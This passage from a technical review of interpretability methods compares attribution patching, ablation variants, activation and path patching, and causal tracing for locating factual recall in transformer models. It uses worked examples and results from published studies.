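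The most direct evidence on recall comes from Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, who compared estimates with measured effects in models of up to 9 billion parameters. They took the five components with the largest measured effects on each task and expressed the average error of the estimates as a percentage of the full range of measured effects. These are the results for the four models they tested on both IOI and factual completion:

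| Model | Error on IOI | Error on factual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15% | 42% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 53% |
| Pythia-410M | 22% | 69% |

The error on factual prompts is roughly three times as large in every model. This may be because the two tasks used different corruptions, rather than because of recall itself. Zhang and Wang swapped names in the IOI prompts, which leaves a sensible sentence, but in the factual prompts they replaced one token at a fixed position with a random token from the vocabulary. A random token can push activations much further from their clean values, where the linear approximation is least reliable. The factual sets were also small, with 35 to 55 prompts. Still, researchers cannot assume that a method validated mainly on IOI will be as accurate on factual recall.

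Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the change, and correct for it with second-order terms, which account for the curvature that a straight line ignores. On IOI, the correction cuts the error for Llama-3.1-8B from 20% to under 4%, but on factual prompts it only cuts it from 53% to 49%. Integrated gradients also left large errors on the factual prompts in the three smaller models. So the better approximations now available don't solve the problem for recall, at least with this kind of corruption.

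Attribution patching ranks heads more accurately than it estimates the sizes of their effects. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang found that 19 of the 20 heads with the largest measured effects were also in attribution patching's top 20. The missing head, L4H11, helps to detect repeated names. It ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution, because attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. This overlap is good for a first shortlist, but leaving out the head with the seventh-largest effect is a serious omission in a claim about which heads make up the circuit.

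Averaging over more prompts doesn't necessarily make attribution patching more accurate. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that its errors for a given component tend to go in the same direction across prompts, so averaging doesn't remove them. Because the errors are consistent, they can be partly corrected. In two Qwen models, the researchers measured some heads' true effects on a separate set of factual prompts and used the errors to adjust the average estimates. This cut the error in the averages by 75% to 79%. The same procedure made the averages 52% worse on IOI in one of the models, so it needs to be checked on each task.

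Agreement also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines two models that control robots and reports no significant correlation between attribution patching and measured effects in one of them (r = 0.09). These models are very different from GPT-2, so the result is weak evidence about factual recall, but it does show that researchers should check the approximation in each model they use it on.

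The gap can be even wider for direct attribution, which leaves out indirect effects by design. *reward-lens* (2026) studies reward models, which score a response instead of predicting the next word. In one model, the last three MLP layers had the highest direct attribution on an example about helpfulness, but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the first two MLP layers and the first attention layer had the largest effects. Everything later in the model depends on those early layers, so corrupting them would disrupt almost any task, and their large effects don't show that the model judges helpfulness there. The two methods measure different things, and neither ranking alone identifies the mechanism.

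### From a high score to an experiment

A head with a high DLA for "Paris" may be adding just as much to every other capital, as the relation heads in Pythia-2.8b do. Checking this takes almost no extra work, because the same calculation works for any word in the vocabulary. If a head contributes no more to "Paris" than to "Rome" or "Madrid", it promotes capitals in general, and some other part of the model must single out Paris.

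Attribution scores can't show whether the model needs a head. The Name Movers in the IOI circuit write the correct name directly into the output, but GPT-2 small can perform almost as well without them. Zhang and colleagues also warn that even accurate scores for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit. EAP scores can also change with the sample of prompts.

Attribution is most useful for deciding which experiments to run. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first to discard most of the edges, then using ACDC to test the rest. Zhang and Wang add a reliability score that compares the estimated curvature with the estimate itself, and this score would have flagged L4H11. In Pythia-410M, it flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those whose estimates were badly wrong, but only about a third of the flagged components had badly wrong estimates.

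Measuring only the top-ranked heads can't reveal the heads that attribution missed. Zhang and colleagues found that the errors on top-ranked components were a poor guide to the errors on the rest. Using those errors to correct the remaining estimates raised the overall error in eight of nine settings, whereas using a small sample drawn from across the whole ranking reduced it. Someone looking for the heads that recall capitals should therefore use some of their experiments to measure heads with unremarkable scores, and the MLP layers too.

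## Ablation: whether recall fails without the heads

Attribution produces a list of heads that seem to promote "Paris". To find out whether the model depends on them, researchers remove their contribution by replacing their outputs with something else, then measure how much worse the model does. This is called ablation, and the size of the measured effect depends heavily on the replacement.

### Four replacements for a head's output

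Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros, as if the head had written nothing. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on another prompt drawn at random. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, add a fourth option. Optimal ablation uses one constant vector for all prompts, chosen to keep the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the intact model's:

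$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction on prompt $x$, $M(x;a)$ is its prediction when the component's output is fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two are. No formula gives $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit of every capital city, a further 2 to the correct one, and nothing to other words. The table shows how three of the replacements change the head's contribution on "The capital of France is".

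| Head's output | Added to "Paris" | Added to "Rome" | "Paris" minus "Rome" | "Paris" minus "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over prompts about France, Italy and Spain | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Resampled from the prompt about Italy | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

Zero ablation removes the head's entire contribution. Mean ablation keeps the head's boost to capitals in general, because all three prompts share it, and removes only the part that varies between them. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with one that favors "Rome", so the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" falls by 4, although the head had contributed only 2.

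The reference set also affects what the ablation removes. Averaging over ordinary text would remove most of the boost to capitals. In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names. This kept the grammar but removed the information about which name occurred twice.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. It can delete information the model was using, or it can "spoof" later components by feeding them misleading information, such as Italy's capital on a prompt about France. It may also produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training, which may make later layers malfunction. Only harm from deletion shows what the head contributed. The constant $a^*$ carries no information about the prompt, so if zeros, the mean or a random sample do more damage than $a^*$, the extra damage must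 come from spoofing.

Li and Janson found that excess to be large when they measured the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, the effect under optimal ablation was 33% of the effect under mean ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 11% of that under zero ablation. The ranking of components by importance also depended on the method. They compared each ranking with the one produced by replacing a component's output with its output on a matched prompt with different names. The correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

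Optimal ablation gives the most favorable estimate of how well a model performs without a component, but the estimate can be too high on a narrow dataset. If "Paris" were the right answer to every prompt, the best constant replacement for the component's output could itself make the model answer "Paris".

Other replacements remove too little. A common way to erase the subject of a factual prompt is to add random noise to its token vectors. Li and Janson found that in GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the average probability of the correct attribute from 30.6% to 12.3%, while replacing the vectors with a trained constant lowered it to 8.7%, so the noise had evidently left part of the subject readable.

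### Blocking the routes to the last token

The best-known ablation experiments on recall remove connections between tokens and leave the heads in place. Geva and colleagues stopped the last token of each prompt from attending to chosen earlier tokens by setting those attention scores to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. They did this in every head of several consecutive layers at once, nine of the 48 in GPT-2 XL and five of the 28 in GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements.

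Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the attribute by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the remaining tokens, which express the relation, reduced the probability by 35% to 45%, mostly in earlier layers. Some of the subject information needed for recall therefore moves directly from the subject tokens to the last token in the middle and upper layers, rather than arriving earlier or through the words in between.

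The method can miss information that moved between the two positions before the blocked layers, which is why Geva and colleagues blocked several layers together. Because attention weights must sum to one, masking "France" also makes a head attend more to the other tokens, which may cause some of the damage.

These results don't identify any particular heads. Nine layers of GPT-2 XL contain 225 heads, and a 60% drop could come almost entirely from five of them or a little from each. Geva and colleagues' analysis of the weights suggests that many heads are involved. In 30% of the cases where attention extracted the attribute in GPT-2 XL, they found a head whose weights map the subject to that attribute. These mappings appeared in 150 different heads.

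Geva and colleagues also zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive MLP layers at the last subject token. Among the 50 words most strongly associated with the subject's vector, the share related to the subject fell by about 88%. Zeroing the attention outputs there reduced it by less than 30%. The balance may differ in other models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more to recall at this position than MLP layers do. In the two GPT models, however, ablating only attention heads does not test the MLP layers, which add most of the information about the subject.

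### When the drop is large

Suppose replacing the outputs of five heads in GPT-2 small with their averages lowers accuracy on capitals from 90% to 30%. The heads may recall capitals, or they may do something that every task requires, or the replacement may have disrupted later layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024) warn in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that ablation can create internal states that no input would produce, and that a model's behaviour in such states is hard to interpret. Removing a single head in the first layer of Qwen2.5, for instance, destroys recall, but this may be because every later layer depends on the first layer's output.

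The most direct control is to ablate other sets of five heads in the same way. These sets should come from the same layers as the candidates, because damage to an early layer can affect every layer after it. There should also be many of them. If the candidates do more harm than three random sets, that is weak evidence, because they would do the most harm one time in four even if they were no different from the others. With 999 random sets, that would happen by chance one time in a thousand.

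Researchers also need to test the ablated model on other tasks, because ablating random heads can't show whether the candidate heads are specific to recall. A good control for the capitals task is as similar to it as possible but doesn't require recall. For example, "I flew from Paris to Rome and then back to" also calls for a city, but the model can copy it from the prompt. If ablating the five heads ruins the model's answer here too, they probably help to produce city names whether the model recalls or copies them.

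A third control is the general language-modelling loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token in ordinary text. A sharp rise means that the heads do something widely useful. A small rise is less informative, because most heads matter on only a few tokens, and an average over all text could easily hide serious damage to one narrow ability. Rushing and Nanda found this sparsity and examined the 2% of tokens to which each head contributed most, to avoid measuring mainly noise.

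Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used some of these controls. They studied how language models grade texts, for example by rating a review from one to five, and identified a set of components that the models use for grading in different formats. They argue that zeroing this set destroys grading while largely sparing factual knowledge in four of the five models. Knowledge is the unrelated ability here, whereas in a study of recall it would be the ability under test. Their table of controls reports only tests of knowledge. The evidence that grading collapses comes from a separate experiment in which they removed the set's connections step by step.

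These are their results for multiple-choice questions on clinical knowledge, where guessing would score about 25%. Each random set had as many heads and MLP layers as the grading set, and the last column gives the mean and standard deviation over three such sets.

| Model | Components zeroed | Accuracy before | Grading set zeroed | Random set zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 head, 9 MLP layers | 78% | 48% | 20% ± 5 |
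| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 MLP layers | 76% | 47% | 22% ± 3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 heads, 4 MLP layers | 79% | 18% | 56% ± 8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 MLP layers | 88% | 85% | 63% ± 31 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 MLP layers | 79% | 82% | 80% ± 3 |

Zeroing the grading set lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on clinical questions by 30 points (top row), which would look like a failure of specificity without the random sets for comparison. Zeroing ten random components of these kinds usually reduces the model to guessing, so the grading set did less harm than expected. The harm was still large, and doing less harm than random sets is much weaker evidence of specificity than doing no harm.

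In Gemma-3-12B, zeroing only the three attention heads in the grading set lowered accuracy on clinical questions from 79% to 63%, whereas zeroing three random heads had no effect. The heads in the grading set evidently do something besides grading. But zeroing them had no effect on a test of pure recall or on two other tests of factual knowledge, so calling them knowledge heads would also be wrong.

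The comparison has two weaknesses. Feldhus and colleagues matched the random sets by size and type but drew them from any layer, while they locate the grading set mainly in the middle and late layers. A random set that happens to include an early MLP layer could do far more damage for that reason alone. They also drew only three random sets. For Qwen2.5-14B the standard deviation is 31 points, so the average of 63% is a poor estimate of what a typical random set does.

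### When the drop is small

Ablation can also miss heads that matter when later components make up for their loss, which researchers call self-repair. In the IOI circuit, for example, backup heads take over when the Name Movers are ablated. These backups do more than replace ablated heads. Rushing and Nanda report that they also copy names in more general text, and that they start copying on IOI prompts when given the input that the Name Movers normally receive.

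In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair during factual recall. Using a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 CounterFact prompts, they replaced the output of one whole layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then recalculated how much each later layer contributed directly to the model's original answer. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the answer's logit, lowered it less. These responses were strongest when the replaced output came from a middle layer, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

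The compensation also grew with the size of the contribution removed. At layer 23 of 32, the original contribution explained 92% of the variation in how much the rest of the model compensated. McGrath and colleagues conclude that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation, which is a problem for ranking components by how much removing them hurts performance.

Rushing and Nanda extended this to single heads, several model families and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct contribution to that logit. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Ablating many of the heads in later layers led to some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, self-repair exceeded the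 head's contribution, so the correct token's logit was higher without the head.

Part of the effect comes from the final division by $\sigma$ and occurs even if no other component compensates for the missing head. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream shrinks the stream and therefore $\sigma$, so the division makes the remaining contributions larger. For example, suppose "Paris" has a logit of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head shrinks $\sigma$ enough to multiply everything else by 1.02. The logit becomes 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5.

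Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. The rescaling affects the logit difference less. If the logit for "Rome" started at 12 and the head didn't affect it, it rises to 12.24, and the difference falls from 3 to 2.55. This drop of 0.45 is close to the 0.5 that the head supplied. Rushing and Nanda also suggest holding $\sigma$ fixed during the ablation, or at least avoiding zero ablation, which changes $\sigma$ the most.

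Some compensation may be a by-product of how layers normally interact. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even without ablation. The correction weakens when the earlier layer writes less. Removing a layer's output would therefore also remove some of the correction, making the net effect smaller than the layer's own contribution. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so the Name Movers' backups need a different explanation.

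How much this matters for finding circuits is debatable. Rushing and Nanda point out that repair is usually incomplete and that a few components matter far more than the rest, so the important ones should still stand out after losing part of their measured effect. This reasoning is less reliable for borderline heads and for narrow sets of prompts on which repair is complete. A set of prompts about capitals is roughly as narrow as the IOI templates, where repair was nearly complete.

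### Two heads, either of which is enough

A simple invented example with two heads shows complete repair. The rest of the model gives "Paris" a logit of 10 and "Rome" a logit of 12. Head A adds 5 to "Paris". Head B, in a later layer, adds 5 to "Paris" only if A hasn't.

| Heads removed | A adds | B adds | "Paris" | "Rome" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 15 | 12 | Paris |
| A | 0 | 5 | 15 | 12 | Paris |
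| B | 5 | 0 | 15 | 12 | Paris |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 10 | 12 | Rome |

Ablating one head at a time would miss both A and B. Direct attribution would find A, which contributes 5, but not B, which contributes nothing until A is ablated.

The choice of score can hide a simpler kind of redundancy. Suppose A and B each always add 2.5 to the logit for "Paris". Removing either one lowers that logit to 12.5, which is still higher than the logit for "Rome", so accuracy stays the same, but the logit difference falls from 3 to 0.5. A study that reported only accuracy would miss both heads.

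Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small would take 10,296 ablations, and testing every set of three would take 487,344. With McGrath and colleagues' procedure, one can narrow the search by removing A, recalculating the direct contributions of all later heads, and looking for any that have increased. B's contribution would rise from 0 to 5, so the next step would be to remove A and B together.

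This also makes it harder to say which head is responsible for the answer. Head A supplies "Paris" in the intact model, but the model can still answer without A as long as the other head remains. A claim of necessity therefore has to be about the pair.

### What a well-controlled ablation supports

A researcher who included controls could report, for example: "On 500 prompts about capitals, replacing the outputs of these five heads in GPT-2 small with their averages reduced the logit difference by 70%. None of 999 random sets of five heads from the same layers reduced it by more than 20%. Performance barely dropped on copying a city from the prompt or predicting ordinary text." This result would show that the five heads together contribute a lot to naming capitals on such prompts, and that their contribution is fairly specific to that task. It would justify saying that the model depends on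 the set, provided the researcher also says how the heads were ablated.

If the logit difference had barely changed, the researcher could conclude that the model can recall the fact without those five heads, but not that they contribute nothing.

Even the strong result wouldn't show whether the heads supply "Paris" or only carry "France" or "capital of" to the last token. Distinguishing these cases requires putting chosen information into the heads, typically by replacing their outputs with those from a paired prompt about another country or relation.

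## Activation patching: whether the heads carry the fact

Activation patching can show what kind of information a head carries, as well as how much the model depends on that head, because the researcher chooses both prompts.

### Three runs on one pair of prompts

The clean prompt is again "The capital of France is", and the corrupted prompt is "The capital of Italy is". The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves the output of every component, then runs it on the corrupted prompt and records the answer. In a third run, the researcher uses the corrupted prompt again but replaces one head's output with its saved output from the clean run. The logits below are invented.

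| Run | "Paris" | "Rome" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (France) | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Corrupted (Italy) | 11 | 14 | −3 |
| Patched (Italy, with one head's output from France) | 14 | 12.5 | 1.5 |

The patch changed the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". For a clean prompt $x$, a corrupted prompt $x'$ and a component $c$, the indirect effect is

$$\text{IE}_c(x,x') = M\big(x';\,a_c(x)\big) - M(x')$$

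where $M$ is the chosen score, $a_c(x)$ is the component's output on the clean prompt, and $M(x';a_c(x))$ is the score on the corrupted prompt with that output inserted. Here the indirect effect is 1.5 − (−3) = 4.5. The total effect of changing the country is $M(x)-M(x')$, or 6, so the patch restored 75% of it.

The percentage can be misleading on its own. A patch that damaged the model so that it no longer preferred either city would bring the logit difference to 0 and appear to restore 50%. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) therefore recommends checking the logits separately. In this example, the logit for "Paris" rose by 3, which damage alone is unlikely to cause.

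### What the corrupted prompt changes

The corrupted prompt $x'$ appears in both terms of the formula, so the same head can have a large effect with one corrupted prompt and none with another. Swapping France for Italy keeps the grammar and the relation the same, so a head that raises every capital equally, as the relation heads in Pythia-2.8b roughly do, produces the same output in both runs, and patching it changes nothing. If the corrupted prompt is "The language of France is" instead, that head can have a large effect, while a head that carries only the name "France" has none.

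Adding random noise to the token vectors for "France" is a much less targeted change. It hides both which country the prompt names and the fact that it names a country at all, and it gives the model an input unlike anything in its training.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found signs that noise disrupts the mechanism being studied. On clean IOI prompts, the Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small put 58% of their attention on the correct name. When the researchers swapped the repeated name for the other one, the heads attended just as selectively to the name that was now correct. When they added noise to the repeated name instead, the heads put 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the heads that normally direct the Name Movers' attention recovered the whole logit difference after a swap, but only about half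 of it after noise.

The results also depend on which tokens are corrupted. In Zhang and Nanda's tests on IOI prompts, corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of the three Name Movers, while corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three with almost every method. A researcher who used only the first kind of corruption could have missed heads that write the answer.

### Noising and denoising

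The experiment with France and Italy used denoising, which puts clean values into a corrupted run. Noising puts corrupted values into a clean run. A successful denoising patch shows that the patched values are sufficient to restore the answer, and a successful noising patch shows that the clean values were necessary to maintain the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two kinds of logic gate.

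In an AND case, the model needs two components at once. Suppose head A brings the subject to the last token, head B brings the relation, and later layers combine them. The clean prompt is "The capital of France is" and the corrupted prompt is "The language of Italy is", which the model completes with "Italian".

| Patched heads | Answer after denoising | Answer after noising |
|---|---|---|
| None | Italian | Paris |
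| A (subject) | French | Rome |
| B (relation) | Rome | French |
| A and B | Paris | Italian |

Neither head alone restores "Paris", so denoising one head at a time would miss both. Noising finds both, because corrupting either one loses "Paris".

In an OR case, either component is enough. Suppose heads A and B can each supply "Paris", and noise on the subject stops both from supplying any capital.

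| Patched heads | Answer after denoising | Answer after noising |
|---|---|---|
| None | No capital | Paris |
| A | Paris | Paris |
| B | Paris | Paris |
| A and B | Paris | No capital |

Now denoising identifies both heads, but noising them one at a time identifies neither. Backup heads create roughly this situation. If the corrupted subject were Italy, the result would be less clear, because one head would supply "Paris" and the other "Rome", and the answer would depend on which head's output was stronger.

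A sweep in one direction can therefore miss important heads even if every measurement is correct. The two directions also support different claims. If five heads restore "Paris" when patched together, they carry enough of the difference between the prompts to determine the answer, but the model may also be able to produce the answer without them.

### Sufficient to restore is not sufficient alone

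A denoising patch can succeed even when the patched component couldn't do the task by itself. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron's clean output still brings back "Prize", because that output was computed on the clean prompt, where the head had already copied "Nobel".

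Patching a late component can restore the clean answer even if that component didn't retrieve the fact. Restoring the residual stream at the last token after the last layer, for example, brings back the clean answer in any model and on any task, because the model calculates its answer from that vector. A late head that restores "Paris" may likewise be passing on something that MLP layers retrieved much earlier. The result also depends on what the two prompts share, such as the relation, and on all the layers after the patched head. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, accordingly calls the activation causally sufficient only "in the target context".

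Patching between prompts that differ in both country and relation can reveal more about what a head carries. Suppose a researcher takes the outputs of five heads on "The language of France is" and inserts them into a run on "The capital of Italy is". If the heads carry the country's name, which later layers convert into a capital, the answer should change to "Paris". If they carry the finished attribute, it should move towards "French", and if they carry the relation, towards "Italian". The test is less conclusive for subject heads, which supply many attributes of France and could make both "Paris" and "French" more likely. The researcher must then find out whether "Paris" comes directly from the heads or from layers that read their output.

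### Patching one connection

Path patching changes a single connection, whereas ordinary patching changes the input to every later component. To patch the path from a head to a later MLP layer, the researcher gives that layer an input in which the head's contribution has its clean value and everything else has its corrupted value. The other components still receive the head's corrupted output. The MLP layer's new output then affects the rest of the model as usual.

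Path patching can test whether L9H8 in GPT-2 small writes the capital itself or passes the country's name to later MLP layers. In an invented example, patching the head raises the logit for "Paris" by 4 when all later components can respond, but by only 0.5 when the researcher patches just the head's direct path to the output. Most of the effect would then depend on later components, as Lv and colleagues' account predicts. Patching the path from the head to the MLP in layer 10 would test whether that layer is responsible.

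Path patching also shows that denoising can miss part of a circuit. In the "Nobel Peace" example, restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to bring back the answer. The connection from the head to the neuron then carries clean information without being patched. But to keep the answer, the researcher has to leave three connections clean, including the one from the head to the neuron, when corrupting all the others. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore describe what denoising finds as a cross-section of the circuit.

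### Causal tracing of facts

The best-known patching study of factual recall is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). It uses causal tracing, a form of denoising that corrupts the input with noise. The researchers collected 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and added noise to the subject's token vectors. The noise, whose standard deviation was three times that of the model's token vectors, lowered the average probability of the correct attribute from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored parts of the model's state to their values from the clean run and measured how far the probability recovered.

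Two places stood out. The first was the last token of the subject, around layer 15 of 48, where restoring the residual stream raised the probability by an average of 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of what the noise had removed. The second was the last token of the prompt in the upper layers, which Meng and colleagues considered unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there.

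They next restored only MLP outputs or only attention outputs. Restoring a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, restoring MLP layers raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention layers raised it by 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more, and restoring ten attention layers centred on layer 32 raised the probability to 16.5%, a gain of about 8 points.

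To test the MLP layers' role, the researchers restored the residual stream at the last subject token but held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped recover the answer, while restoring higher layers still did. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead did not have this effect. So the clean information in the lower layers affected the answer mainly through the middle MLP layers.

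Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts about the subject and that attention in the upper layers copies them to the last token. Their late site, in the upper attention layers, is the study's closest evidence for heads that carry a fact. But neither restoring ten attention layers at once, as they did, nor blocking whole layers, as Geva and colleagues did, identifies individual heads. The early site, in the middle MLP layers, is evidence against explaining recall with attention heads alone.

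The best location also evidently varies between facts, which the averages don't show. When the researchers chose the best ten-layer MLP window separately for each prompt, the probability recovered to 23.6% on average, compared with 15.0% for the best fixed location. For "Windows Media Player", the first word of the name, rather than the last, was decisive for recalling Microsoft.

Later tracing has mostly found the same two sites. Meng and colleagues saw similar patterns in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, with a larger role for attention in the first layers at the last subject token. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) confirmed this early attention effect in GPT-J, but its path experiments suggested that attention there is not an important mediator of recall. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an early MLP site and a late attention site in four models,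 two of which (LLaDA and Dream) fill in masked words from context on both sides instead of predicting the next word. But *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that many factual traces don't show this division of labour between MLP and attention layers, and that the division is unstable even in averages.

### How much depends on the method

Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiment in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. When they added noise to the subject, they found a clear peak around layer 16 at the last subject token. This peak was two to five times higher than when they swapped subjects instead, depending on how many layers they restored together. They don't conclude that the noise results are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping produced the sharper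 peak. But the evidence that MLP recall is concentrated in a few middle layers is weaker than the original traces suggest.

Restoring several layers together also sharpens the peak. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a window of layers jointly with the sum of the layers' separate effects. The highest joint effect was 1.40 times the highest sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Several layers may have an effect together that none has alone, and a joint patch also stops corrupted information from passing between them. In either case, the result is evidence about the whole window, not about the layer at its centre alone.

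The choice of score also affects where a fact seems to be. After swapping subjects, Zhang and Nanda compared the MLP effects at the last subject token with those at the middle subject tokens. The last token's effects were 4.33 times as large when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times as large when they measured logit difference. Probability is an exponential function of the logits, so a modest change in the logits affects it much more near the point where an answer overtakes its rivals than elsewhere.

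Probability can also miss components that reduce the correct answer's score. In an IOI experiment, the corrupted run gave the original correct name a probability of only 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than three percentage points. As a result, probability detected only one of the two Negative Name Movers, the heads that reduce the correct name's score, while the logit difference detected both.

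Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping in a similar subject where possible, using the logit difference, and trying single layers before windows. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer the logit difference but recommend computing several scores, since agreement among them is stronger evidence than any one score. They suggest exploring a model with prompts that differ narrowly and confirming a circuit with prompts that vary everything the circuit supposedly depends on. On this advice, France and Italy are a good pair for finding candidate heads, but a single pair is too narrow to confirm a claim about recall.

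Rewording the prompt can also change where tracing locates a fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three prompts. The most important layer was 16 for "is in the middle of", 12 for a prompt beginning "You can find" and 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". One fact in three wordings doesn't show how common the problem is, but it makes a claim like "layer 16 stores this fact" hard to defend.

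### Traced locations and successful edits

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, changing the weights there should be a good way to change the fact. Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to do this. ROME treats part of an MLP layer as a memory that returns a value for each key, where the key represents a subject. To change the model's location for the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, ROME makes a small change to the layer's weights so that the key for "Space Needle" returns a vector that leads to "Paris". The edits usually worked, and the researchers took this as support for their account of how the model stores facts.

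Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing effects predict editing success, using 652 facts that GPT-J knows. For each fact and layer, they compared the tracing effect with how much ROME raised the probability of a new, false answer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, which ROME normally edits in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effects raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits to layers 4 to 9 still changed them.

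ROME achieved 99% of the possible increase at layer 6 and over 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there is little for tracing to predict and this test may be uninformative. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. One of its largest gains, still only about 3 points, came when the edit had to restore the right answer despite noise on the subject, a task designed to resemble tracing.

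Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing identifies where the model's activations carry information about a fact, whereas someone editing the model needs to know where changing the weights will alter the answer. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer may override what others contribute. Their hypothesis is: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They do not infer that tracing is wrong, and they credit it with pointing to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

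Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, we should expect edits to succeed at several middle layers, but a successful edit at one layer is little evidence of which layer the model was using before.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with attention heads. An earlier study had identified 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B as important for truthfulness. Adding a vector to these heads' outputs made the model's answers more truthful, and the same kind of edit at random heads worked significantly less well. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set, random sets of 16 heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as training across all the heads. Five of 24 randomly chosen single heads were also as effective.

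The result of Wang and Veitch doesn't carry over directly to patching, because a trained edit can give a head an output that it never produces in normal use, while patching inserts only values that the model computed on a real prompt. Still, changing a head's output can change the answer even if the model doesn't normally use that head to find it, and random heads are as useful a control for patching as for ablation.

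### Thirty-five components that suppress an answer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, used patching to find a fairly small set of components with a strong combined effect on a model's factual answers. They told Llama-2 chat models to complete a factual statement truthfully without saying a certain word. If the statement is "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" and the forbidden word is "California", the two instructions conflict. On average, the odds of the correct answer were over 1,000 times lower when it was forbidden than when some other word was. The task therefore involves suppressing an answer the model could otherwise give, which is related to recall but different from it.

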